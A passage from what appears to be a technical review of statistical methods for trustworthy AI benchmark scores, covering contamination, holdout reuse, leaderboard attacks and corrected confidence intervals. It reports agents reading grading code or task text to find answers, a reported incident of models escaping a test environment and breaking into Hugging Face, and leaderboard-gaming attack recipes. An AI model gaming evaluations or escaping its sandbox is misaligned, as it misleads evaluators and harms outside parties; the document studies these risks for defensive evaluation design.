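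Another option is to write new items after all of the model's training, including post-training, has ended. The model can't have trained on those exact items, but it may have seen older versions of the same problems. New items may also differ in difficulty. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified and 17.27 percent of the 110 newer tasks, but contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks came from different collections. The protection also ends once the items are public, because later models can train on them.

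An outside body can run the test on data that developers never see, as AITE, the US program mentioned earlier, does. According to NIST's July road map (2026), organizations with original data propose a task, developers submit models, and NIST publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The program began with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *FAQs* list the initial subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos.

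Blind testing removes the need to trust a developer's account of how it handled data, but it still depends on the data provider not having already published or shared the items. Participation is voluntary, so developers may submit only the models they expect to do well. NIST warns against expecting the results to carry over to new data and tasks. Even hidden items can leak information if developers repeatedly receive scores on them.

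### Answers found during the test

An agent with tools can find an answer during the test that it never saw in training. Sometimes the answer is in the task itself. According to earlier work described in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), 32.67 percent of successful solutions on SWE-bench involved tasks whose description or comments already contained the fix. An agent with internet access may find the fix online, and an agent with access to the grading code may learn what the tests check. These leaks raise the score on both halves of a random split. Writing new items won't help if the agent can open the file with the answers.

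PYMNTS links the launch of AITE to reports that OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident strengthened calls for test environments that give models fewer chances to manipulate or memorize evaluation data.

Agents working on different items may also be able to communicate. If one agent can pass what it learns to others, results on unrelated items are no longer independent, and grouping items by passage or repository won't correct the standard error. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping answers and grading code on a separate machine, grading only after the agent has finished, and searching the logs for forbidden access. They should also decide in advance how to score a run in which an agent broke the rules. Dropping such runs would change the mix of items, because agents may be more likely to look for answers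 on tasks they can't solve.

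## Consulting the held-out split more than once

Keeping a reporting split secret stops models from training on its items, but it doesn't keep the split fresh, because every score the developer sees reveals something about the items and can guide what the developer tries next. Adaptive reuse means scoring new candidates on data whose earlier results influenced how the developer made or chose those candidates.

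### Learning hidden answers from scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a benchmark has n hidden yes-or-no items, and its operator tells each participant what share of their answers is correct. The attacker takes three steps:

1. Submit k sets of answers generated by coin flips.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50 percent.
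3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sets give.

With 1,000 items, a random set scores 50 percent on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The kept sets are the lucky ones, and they average about 51.3 percent. Each is therefore a very weak expert on these particular items, and because the sets are independent, a majority vote among them does much better than any one of them. Its expected score is roughly

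Φ( 0.56 × √(k/n) )

where Φ(x) is the share of the standard bell curve below x. When k is much smaller than n, this exceeds 50 percent by about 22 × √(k/n) points. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack gains an advantage of at least the order of √(k/n) with probability two thirds. For 1,000 items, the approximation gives:

| Random submissions | Best single submission | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
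| 20 | 53% | 53% |
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 500 | 55% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

The middle column shows the winner's curse from one round of selection, which grows very slowly with the number of candidates. The vote's score is inflated far more because the attacker builds the vote from all the earlier scores. After 1,000 submissions, the naive interval around that score runs from about 69 to 74 percent, while the vote's true pass rate on new items is 50 percent.

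Rounding the scores helps little unless the rounding is coarser than about 1/√n. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on Kaggle, a machine learning competition platform that at the time rounded scores to five decimal places. They used 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attack, which doesn't require knowing which labels count, produced a final submission that had a strongly inflated public score but did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels.

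An analyst who consults the held-out split more than once can inflate the score by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label, all of it random noise. Their analyst splits the data in half, keeps only the measurements that correlate with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combines 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63 percent on both halves, although no classifier can beat 50 percent on new data. The procedure looks careful because the analyst checked every measurement on the held-out half.

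### Publishing only a pleasing score

A team can also misuse a split by publishing only when it likes the result. Suppose every version of its model has a true pass rate of 70 percent, the reporting split has 500 items, and the team will publish at 73 percent or above. Each version has about a 7 percent chance of reaching 73 percent by luck. When a version falls short, the team revises it and scores it again on the same items. If the revisions don't change the true pass rate and the versions' scores are independent, the team has a 52 percent chance of publishing within ten versions. The published score averages 73.9 percent, and an interval of plus or minus 4.0 points around it contains the true rate only about 65 percent of the time.

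A team that makes one version and shelves it if it scores below 73 percent will publish far less often. But its published scores follow the same distribution, so coverage among its published intervals is also 65 percent. Readers can't detect this selection from the report, where the team may truthfully state that it fixed its model before the test.

The effect depends on the score the team requires before it publishes. If it requires at least 70 percent, 95 percent of the published intervals still contain the true rate, but all the intervals that miss are too high. If it requires at least 74 percent, almost none of the published intervals will contain the true rate.

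A team can avoid this by committing, before it sees the score, to publish it. If it wants to keep developing after a disappointing result, it needs new test items. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organizers of repeated challenges to maintain several test sets, so that after each round they can turn the used one into a validation set.

### How many items adaptive reuse requires

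A large benchmark can evaluate an enormous number of models if nobody uses its scores to design them. For k models fixed in advance, the chance that any score is more than ε away from its true pass rate is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

To keep every score within 3 points of its true value with 95 percent confidence, this bound requires about 5,900 items for 1,000 models and 9,700 for a million. The number of items needed grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

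If the operator publishes exact scores and developers may adapt to them, the number of held-out items needed can grow in proportion to k, the number of submissions. Limiting the majority vote's advantage to 3 points takes about 56 items per submission, or 56,000 items for 1,000 submissions and 56 million for a million. Adding suitable noise to the scores can reduce the growth to roughly √k. Blum and Hardt cite proofs that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no computationally efficient method can use n held-out items to answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions accurately.

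Several defenses work by limiting how many different messages the developer could receive. If the split can influence development only through the operator's replies, and everything else stays fixed, each possible sequence of replies leads to one candidate. With M possible sequences, at most M candidates can arise, and the list of them is, in principle, fixed before anyone draws the items. The bound for models fixed in advance therefore applies, with M in place of k. A yes-or-no reply at most doubles M, while an exact score on n items can multiply it by n + 1.

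This makes the earlier example easy to fix if the team learns only whether each version passed or failed its threshold, and stops at the first pass. The team reaches a tenth version only if the first nine fail, so only one sequence of versions is possible. If it limits itself to ten versions, a Bonferroni margin of 5.8 points instead of 4.0 gives a valid interval for whichever version it publishes.

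### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues designed an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls what a developer learns from held-out data. Applied to a benchmark with a selection split and a held-out split, it handles each candidate as follows:

1. It compares the candidate's scores on the two splits.
2. If they differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds some random noise, it returns the selection score. The developer learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
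3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes the replies differentially private, which means that replacing any single item would barely change the probability of any reply. This keeps a developer from detecting the influence of individual items and tuning a candidate to them. The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the number of items, as long as the two scores seldom disagree. In the experiment with pure noise, Thresholdout prevented the analyst from overfitting to the held-out half, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 4 points.

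The formal guarantee requires more held-out items than most benchmarks have. With the constants in the published theorem, a developer who wants 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95 percent confidence, needs about 5.5 million items, even with a budget of only one disagreement. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiment and say that the values in the proof are not intended for direct application.

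### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose an algorithm, the Ladder, that aims to report accurately only the best score so far, rather than every submission's score. If a new score exceeds the best published score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the developer learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement.

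With a step of 5 points, the best score can improve at most about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. A list of when these improvements happened and what the new scores were describes the complete history of replies. Blum and Hardt count the possible histories and show that the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

( log(kn) / n )^(1/3)

The number of submissions now appears only inside a logarithm, but the bound is still weak for benchmarks of ordinary size. For 100 submissions on 1,000 items, it can't guarantee an error below about 33 points, whatever the step.

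The Ladder did much better than this in practice. Under a version of the attack adapted to it, scores stayed close to the truth, because each lucky record score is harder to beat than the last, which leaves the attacker few useful submissions to combine. For this test, Blum and Hardt used a variant that automatically sets its step to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the rankings barely changed.

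Participants can weaken the protection by opening more accounts, since each account has its own Ladder and gets its own series of replies. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy then grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Why image benchmarks and competitions held up

Researchers had used the same image benchmarks for years by the time this theory appeared, so they had reason to expect badly inflated scores. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

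They separate the drop for each model into three parts:

old score − new score = (old score − true rate on old population) + (true rate on old population − true rate on new population) + (true rate on new population − new score)

The first part includes any effect of adaptive reuse. The second arises if the new images are harder, and the third is ordinary sampling noise, which is too small to explain drops of this size. Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models to distinguish the first two. If developers had been fitting their models to the old test set, later models should have lost more accuracy on the new one, because they were developed after more years of feedback from the old one.

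"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" tested existing models on newly collected test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models with higher original scores tended to lose less accuracy, whereas overfitting from repeated use of the old test sets would be expected to make them lose more. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much simpler method fell from 85.6 to 73.1. Each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Choosing only the easiest new images reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly, and the paper concludes that slightly harder images caused the drop. A small effect of adaptive reuse could still be hidden in these results, because a harder test also changes the gaps between models.

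The old intervals can be unreliable for new images even when the rankings are stable. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9 percent on the original set, with a 95 percent interval from 82.5 to 83.2, but 72.2 percent on the new set. The interval may have been accurate for images selected exactly as the originals were, but it was far too high for images that other researchers collected by nearly the same procedure.

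Kaggle competitions provide a cleaner test, because their public and final scores use different items from the same source. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) examined more than one hundred competitions in which participants could repeatedly check their progress on the public leaderboard, while a separate test set, used only once, determined the final ranking. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

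One reason may be how researchers use scores. Blum and Hardt point out that analysts who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are effectively running the Ladder themselves. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offer another explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62 percent. This similarity limits inflation when the split is reused, as it does in a single round of selection.

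Mania and colleagues calculate how many models researchers could evaluate to within 1 point, with 95 percent confidence, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The ordinary bound allows 257,397 models, and accounting for the models' similarity raises this about fourfold. Both figures hold only if nobody used the scores to design the models, so they don't fully explain why adaptive reuse did so little harm.

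Many AI benchmarks also lack ImageNet's size. The standard error on 500 items is ten times as large as on 50,000, which gives a developer much more chance variation to exploit. Tuning can do harm even in conventional machine learning. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of automated searches for good model settings and found some overfitting to the validation data in about 40 percent of them.

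### Research agents and short descriptions

AI agents can try hundreds of models against one validation set in a single project. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) studied whether this causes overfitting, using Claude agents on eight tasks that ranged from image classification to language modelling. They tested an idea from *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which estimates overfitting from the length of the description that an expert who had seen no test-set results would need to rebuild a model. The length matters because a short description can't carry much information about the test items.

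In the first experiment, one agent improved a model using validation scores. A second agent summarized the first agent's strategy in at most 32 tokens, and a third tried to rebuild the model from that summary and the training data. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5 percent at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Scores on separate held-out data stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks.

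This is more useful as evidence about how the agents work than as a source of confidence intervals. The formal bound covers the rebuilt model, not the original, and it is loose because it allows for every possible string of tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation items, the margin for a 32-token summary is about 20 percentage points.

In the second experiment, the agent learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. This one-bit version of the Ladder produced models that did as well on held-out data as those from agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. It also gives usable intervals. The agent could submit up to 50 models, and the process stopped after seven improvements, counting the first model as one. The other six improvements could fall anywhere among the remaining 49 submissions, which allows 49-choose-6 possible histories, or about 14 million.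 With 5,000 items, a simple bound gives a margin of 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. A sharper calculation reduced the margins on the five classification tasks to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. With 1,000 items, the simple bound would give 5.3 and 10.5 points.

Bertran and colleagues also made agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. Agents working from short summaries couldn't reproduce any of these 38 results, or six of the other 64. But the overfitting agents often trained directly on the validation examples, so this doesn't show that the method would detect the subtler overfitting that comes from scores alone. The researchers also acknowledge that the language model may have seen some of the validation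 data in pretraining, which would bypass both restrictions.

### Many ways to be best

The Ladder protects a leaderboard with one ranking, but AI benchmarks often report separate results for mathematics, coding, safety and other tasks. Users who weight these tasks differently will prefer different models. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that reporting separate results gives developers many more opportunities to learn about the hidden items.

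For example, suppose three models arrive in turn, with these error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Second | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Third | 90% | 10% | 50% |

A leaderboard that uses equal weights releases no new score for the third model, which is worse than the second, but one that lets users choose the weights must list the third model as the best for anyone who cares only about task 2. The number of models that can be clearly best under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and listing each new best model can reveal more information about the held-out split.

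Allouah and Duchi calculate how many items a benchmark needs in the worst case to track the best score under every weighting of the criteria. For a fixed number of criteria, the requirement grows with log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of log k, it grows with √k, as it does for answering k adaptive questions in general. Since log k grows slowly, a modest number of criteria can remove the Ladder's advantage. The √k requirement still applies when only the identity of an approximately best model is announced, without its score.

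To test this on real data, they attacked saved results from four language model benchmarks. The attacker picks two existing models that are good at different items and creates thousands of "routers", each of which randomly assigns every prompt to one of the two models. The attacker then submits the routers and combines the promising ones by majority vote. This adapts Blum and Hardt's attack to items on which random answers would almost always be wrong.

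The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With single-score feedback, the leaderboard showed a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With multi-criteria feedback, it showed a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on at least one. The researchers measured the difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. They also measured how often the final router was a false winner, ranking first on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

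| Benchmark | Score gap, many criteria | Score gap, single score | False winners, many criteria | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

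Each gap is the 90th percentile over 250 trials. The final router never ranked first on the held-out items.

The single-score leaderboard in this comparison was weaker than a true Ladder because it revealed every new record, however small. When the researchers required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell to 8 percent with a single score and 67 percent with many criteria. They also propose a Frontier Ladder, which adds noise and releases a model's results only if the model clearly improves on earlier ones under some weighting. Requiring larger improvements blocks more lucky results but also hides more real gains.

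The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the other benchmarks, all designed to exploit the feedback. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the reassuring studies of ImageNet and Kaggle mostly concern a single ranking, so they are weak evidence about leaderboards that publish a score for every task. Publishing results for each item, as NIST's draft guidance suggests, gives submitters even more information. On a hidden yes-or-no test, a submitter could work out the entire answer key from the item-level results of one submission.

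### Accepting changes in self-improving agents

Some AI systems repeatedly rewrite their own prompts, code or training methods and use a benchmark to decide which changes to keep. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called REUSE for such systems. In each round, the system proposes up to K changes, and REUSE compares each changed version with the current one on the same n items. It returns only its decision to reject all the changes or promote a particular one.

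For pass-or-fail items, the test uses only those that one version passes and the other fails. If a change makes no real difference, each version should pass about half of these. REUSE calculates the probability that chance alone would give the changed version at least as many passes as it got, and promotes the change only if this probability is small enough. If several changes meet this threshold, it promotes the one with the largest measured improvement.

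REUSE sets the limit by counting every history of decisions that could have led to the comparison. Suppose p promotions have occurred before round t. They could have happened in any p of the previous t − 1 rounds, and each could have been any of K changes. The number of possible histories is therefore C(t − 1, p) × K^p, where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds from t − 1. Each history leads to K new comparisons, and every one of these receives an error budget of

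δ(t, p) = α × w_t × v_p / [ C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1) ]

Here α is the total permitted chance of error, and the weights are

w_t = 1 / [ t(t + 1) ] and v_p = 1 / [ (p + 1)(p + 2) ]

Multiplying δ(t, p) by the number of possible comparisons gives α × w_t × v_p. Each set of weights adds up to at most 1, so the budgets for all rounds and histories add up to at most α. The method therefore accounts for choosing among several changes, testing in many rounds, and designing new changes in response to earlier decisions.

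The budgets shrink quickly. With α = 0.05 and eight changes per round, each comparison in round 1 gets 0.0016. By round 100, after three promotions, there are about 80 million possible histories, and each comparison gets about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. Sun and colleagues give an approximate formula for the smallest real improvement that REUSE can reliably detect:

√( 2d × ln(2/δ) / n )

where d is the share of items on which the two versions differ. If d is 10 percent and there are 2,000 items, this is 2.7 points in round 1 and 6.0 points in round 100. With 10,000 items, it is 1.2 and 2.7 points.

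### The 200-round experiment

Sun and colleagues had a small language model improve a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with up to eight changes per round, and the researchers repeated it 30 times for each method. They counted a promotion as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 evaluation items, the results included:

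| Rule for promoting changes | Real improvement | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured gain in each round | 7.0 points | 13.0 | 75 |
| Elite, an evolutionary search | 6.7 points | 14.3 | 89 |
| Separate 5 percent test for each change | 6.5 points | 6.4 | 4 |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 tests | 2.4 points | 1.3 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.0 points | 3.2 | 0 |

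Elite made 89 false promotions, 20.7 percent of its promotions and the highest share of any method. REUSE and Bonferroni made none, although Bonferroni doesn't formally account for adaptive reuse. Bonferroni achieved much less improvement than REUSE, but the difference was small with 10,000 items (6.9 points versus 7.2).

REUSE's advantage on 2,000 items may come from using development data to decide which changes to test, an option that Sun and colleagues describe. It can't come from a larger error budget. Bonferroni tests each change at 0.05/1,600, or about 0.00003. If REUSE also used α = 0.05 and tested all eight changes, its significance threshold was stricter than that in every round after its first promotion. The experiment compares complete procedures, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of REUSE's error allocation.

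False promotions also did little damage to the final program. Choosing the best measured gain in each round produced 75 of them but yielded as much real improvement as REUSE, and the improvement measured on the evaluation items was only 0.4 points too high. This is consistent with the mild effects on Kaggle. The main benefit of REUSE here was a more reliable record of which changes had helped.

### What REUSE guarantees

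REUSE guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in the run is a real improvement on the item population. It also keeps a running lower bound on the total improvement since the start, which is valid simultaneously. Thirty runs without a false promotion are too few to confirm this, since they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9.5 percent per run. The guarantee instead rests on a proof, which assumes that the items are independent draws from the population and that the developer learns nothing about them except the decisions. It no longer holds if the agent sees scores or individual results, or if its underlying model trained on the items.

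Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the measured score. A promoted change could still make the system less safe, more expensive, or worse at tasks outside the population. Sun and colleagues list safety and cost as subjects for future work. REUSE may also reject many real improvements, especially late in a run.

The guarantee also does not provide an ordinary confidence interval for the final system's pass rate. A team could construct one by allowing for every possible history, but it would be wide. For 200 rounds with eight changes each and exactly three promotions, there are about 670 million histories. By a rough normal approximation, a 95 percent interval that allows for all of them is 3.3 times as wide as the textbook interval. With 10,000 reused items, it would be about as wide as a textbook interval from 900 items the team had left untouched until the end.

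## Selection-corrected intervals that use all the data

Splitting discards part of the evidence about the winner and leaves fewer items for choosing it. Several methods avoid these losses by using the same items for selection and reporting, then correcting the interval. Unlike splitting, these corrections require some knowledge of how the team chose, ranging from the number of candidates to the exact selection rule.

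### Intervals that allow for every candidate

The Bonferroni correction needs only the number of candidates, K. It replaces the 1.96 in the textbook interval with the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05/(2K). For 20 candidates that value is 3.02, which gives a margin of 4.4 points on all 1,000 items, compared with 4.0 from an even split. Bonferroni's margin is narrower than the split's with fewer than about nine candidates and wider with more. With 100 candidates, it is 5.0 points.

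An interval for the top scorer alone can be narrower. *Post-Selection Inference via Algorithmic Stability* (Zrnic and Jordan, 2022) describes a correction by Benjamini and colleagues that uses 0.05/(K + 1) in place of 0.05/(2K). If all candidates have the same margin, the winner's interval is too high only if at least one of the K candidates scored more than the margin above its true rate. The interval is too low only if the winner scored more than the margin below its true rate. The candidate with the highest true rate scored no better than the winner, so it must then also have scored more than the margin below its own true rate. This adds only one event to the K above, which is why the correction divides 0.05 by K + 1. The margin for 20 candidates becomes 4.1 points, and the crossing point with an even split moves to about 17 candidates.

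Bonferroni gives the same margin whether the candidates are unrelated or nearly identical. A team that has every candidate's result on every item can instead estimate how correlated the candidates' errors are and set the margin from the distribution of the largest error. Under a normal approximation, the margin for 20 candidates is 4.2 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 3.6 points at 0.9. At about 0.7, it equals the 4.0-point margin from sample splitting.

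Using all the items also improves the choice of candidate. In the earlier example of 20 candidates with differing true rates, the winner on all 1,000 items was 0.4 points better on average than the winner on half. If the candidates' average true rate is 70 percent, the lower end of the interval, which a cautious buyer would look at, averages about 71.7 percent with Bonferroni and 70.4 with the split. But Bonferroni doesn't correct the winner's score, so a reader who ignores the margin will still be misled.

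The team must count every candidate it might have reported, including those it abandoned, but the count can be rough. If it corrects for 20 equally good candidates when there were 50, coverage is still about 94 percent. If there were 200, coverage falls to about 78 percent. If the team designed later candidates after seeing earlier scores, it must instead count all the candidates that could have arisen, as in the section on repeated use.

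### Conditioning on the win

Conditional methods ask how high the winner's score would tend to be, given that it won. Neufeld and colleagues work this out for independent candidates with normally distributed errors. If the runner-up scored l, the winner must have scored above l, so its score follows a bell curve with everything below l cut off. For a true rate μ, the probability that the winner scores above x is

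[ 1 − Φ((x − μ)/SE) ] / [ 1 − Φ((l − μ)/SE) ]

The 95 percent interval contains every μ for which this probability, at the observed score x, lies between 0.025 and 0.975. With a standard error of 1.45 points, it extends this far from the winner's score:

| Lead over the runner-up | Below the score | Above the score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |
| 3 points | 3.4 points | 2.8 points |
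| 1 point | 8.0 points | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 15.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 points | 78 points | 1.1 points |

Suppose the winner scored 73 percent and the runner-up 72.5. A candidate with a true rate of 60 percent would almost never reach 72.5, but when it did, it would usually score only slightly higher, as the winner did here. So once the analysis takes the win as given, the data can't rule out 60 percent. With 20 equally good candidates, the average lead is only about 0.7 points, and at that lead the interval extends almost 12 points below the score.

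*A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals* (2020) links the infinite average width of such intervals to this kind of one-sided cut-off. The calculation also fails if an engineer dropped the top scorer for an informal reason, because the released model then didn't need the highest score.

### Limiting the damage from close finishes

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey developed a hybrid method that keeps the conditional interval from becoming so wide. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains the construction, which for the 20 candidates could work like this:

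1. Set aside a tenth of the permitted 5 percent error and compute simultaneous intervals at the 99.5 percent level. Their margin is 5.3 points.
2. Assume that all of these intervals contain their true rates. The winner's score then can't be more than 5.3 points above its true rate, so its distribution has an upper cut-off as well as a lower one.
3. Compute the conditional interval from this distribution at a level of 0.95/0.995, or 95.5 percent.

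The interval can't extend more than 5.3 points below the score, however small the lead over the runner-up. With a lead of 6 points, it extends 2.9 points below, barely more than the naive interval. However, the hybrid method guarantees only unconditional coverage, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. The same paper found that the method performed extremely well on width in simulations.

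Locally simultaneous inference, which Zrnic and Fithian introduced in *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022), corrects only for candidates that could plausibly have won. If only three of the 20 qualified, and the screening used a tenth of the permitted error, the margin would be 3.5 points. But each observed score may be as much as 5.3 points from its true rate, and so may each score in another repetition. A basic version can therefore exclude only candidates that trail the leader by more than four times 5.3 points, or about 21 points. This offers little benefit for neighbouring checkpoints, which usually score within a few points of each other.

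*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) introduces the zoom correction, which gives intervals for all candidates at once but is most precise for the most promising ones. It works when the correlations between candidates are unknown, and in that case it always improves on Bonferroni. In experiments, it also beat locally simultaneous inference, an earlier method by the same researchers. When a normal approximation holds and the correlations are known, the hybrid method usually gives the narrowest intervals. Zrnic and Fithian suggest using the zoom correction in the hybrid method's first step to improve on both.

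### Choosing by lottery

In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) keep conditional coverage by drawing the winner at random, with probabilities that strongly favour high scores, instead of always taking the top scorer.

The probabilities come from the softmax formula that SIREN uses for its weights, with τD in place of τ. D is essentially the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and τ controls how random the draw is. SIREN averages the candidates, whereas here the team draws one and releases it.

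The lottery helps because a narrow lead no longer decides the outcome. A candidate could have won with a slightly lower score, so its win is weaker evidence that its score was lucky. The formula also gives the exact chance of selection at every possible score, which makes the correction easy to calculate.

The team can limit the loss in quality in advance by setting τ to q/ln K, which guarantees that the drawn candidate's score is, on average, at most q × D below the top score. With 20 candidates, D of 1.45 points and q of 0.3, the average loss is at most 0.43 points. In the paper's main simulation, the ordinary conditional intervals were about six times as long as the lottery's. Splitting the data in half gave intervals about as long as the lottery's but chose much worse candidates. The zoom correction gave longer intervals than the lottery and failed to provide conditional coverage.

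The method also covers leaderboards that rank models by pairwise comparisons, although its guarantees there hold only for large samples. The team must accept the first draw, because the formula no longer describes the selection if the team redraws until its favourite wins.

How much noise a team needs depends heavily on the method. Zrnic and Jordan add random noise to every score before selection and prove that a simple correction then accounts for the selection. One setting of their formula gives a margin of 3.8 points for the 20 candidates. But that setting adds noise with a typical size of 9.4 points, so the choice among candidates a few points apart would be close to random. An even split of the data gives nearly the same margin and a much better choice.

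### Carving, thinning and fission

In data carving, the team chooses a candidate on the selection split, as in sample splitting, but then computes the interval from all the items, conditional on that choice. This recovers whatever information the choice didn't use. In the normal approximation with an even split, the margin would be close to 2.8 points after a clear win and would approach 4.0 after a narrow one. Carving always beats splitting in principle but can be hard to carry out. It needs a formal selection rule, and Neufeld and colleagues note that software for it is not generally available.

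Data thinning divides each score instead of dividing the items. For a normally distributed score Y with a known standard error SE, the team chooses a share ε for selection and draws noise ζ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)SE². It then computes

selection part = εY + ζ

reporting part = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

The two parts add up to Y, and their covariance is

ε(1 − ε)SE² − ε(1 − ε)SE² = 0

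For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence. Suppose a model scores 74 percent, ε is one half, and the noise is 0.4. The parts are then 37.4 and 36.6, and doubling them gives a score of 74.8 percent for ranking and 73.2 percent for reporting. The reported score has a standard error of SE/√(1 − ε), or 2.05 points, so the margin is 4.0 points, the same as with an even split. Unlike splitting, thinning also works when only the total score is available.

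An outsider who has only a leaderboard's published totals can't apply this method reliably. The entries faced the same items, so their errors are correlated, and the noise must have the same correlations. The totals don't show what those correlations are, and *Decomposing Gaussians with Unknown Covariance* (2024) proves that a single set of normal measurements can't be thinned when their covariances are unknown. If the outsider uses independent noise on positively correlated scores, the winner's reported score will tend to be too low.

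Thinning has a clearer advantage when observations aren't interchangeable. In one of Neufeld and colleagues' simulations, a tree divided 200 observations into groups. Splitting sometimes left a group with no reporting data, which made its interval infinitely wide. This never happened with thinning. A benchmark category of four questions likewise has about a 6 percent chance of landing entirely in the selection half. But thinning can't help there, because four pass-or-fail results don't follow a bell curve, and a single result can't be thinned at all.

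*Generalized Data Thinning Using Sufficient Statistics* (Dharamshi and colleagues, 2023) proves that a pass-or-fail result can't be thinned. Thinning would require expressing the result as a sum of independent random parts. If each part can take at least two values, the sum can take at least three: both parts low, one low and one high, or both high. A pass-or-fail result has only two values, so no such parts exist.

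A count of passes can be thinned, but this amounts to splitting the items. If a model passes 740 of 1,000 items, the analyst draws at random the number of those passes that would fall in a random half of the items. If the model has attempted each item ten times, the analyst can also use five attempts for selection and five for reporting. As explained earlier, splitting the attempts supports an interval only for benchmark accuracy.

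Data fission does not require the two parts to be independent. For pass-or-fail results, *Data fission* (Leiner, Duan and colleagues, 2023) flips each result with a known probability, p. The team selects a model using the noisy results, then analyses the real results conditional on the noisy ones. If a model's true pass rate is 70 percent and p is 20 percent, about 90 percent of noisy passes and 37 percent of noisy fails would really be passes. The analyst estimates the true rate by finding the value whose predicted percentages best fit the observed ones. With 1,000 items, the margin would be about 3.4 points.

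A split that reserves 680 items for reporting gives the same margin and usually leads to a better choice. In the earlier example of two candidates that differ by 2 points, the team would pick the better candidate about 74 percent of the time with independent flips, compared with 87 percent with the split. Flipping creates differences on items where the candidates actually had the same result. Fission is also harder to apply when candidates share items, because one candidate's noisy result then provides information about another's real result, and the formula for a single candidate isn't enough.

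### Bootstrap limits for a shortlist

The methods so far come from general statistics. Rink and Brannath (2022), in *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance*, designed one specifically for choosing among trained models. A team first uses other data to pick a shortlist, then scores the shortlist on the evaluation items and chooses again. The method gives a lower limit on the final model's performance:

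1. Draw thousands of new samples from the evaluation items, with replacement, keeping all models' results on an item together. Recompute every model's score on each sample.
2. Convert each recomputed score into a percentile among that model's own recomputed scores, and record the highest percentile in each sample.
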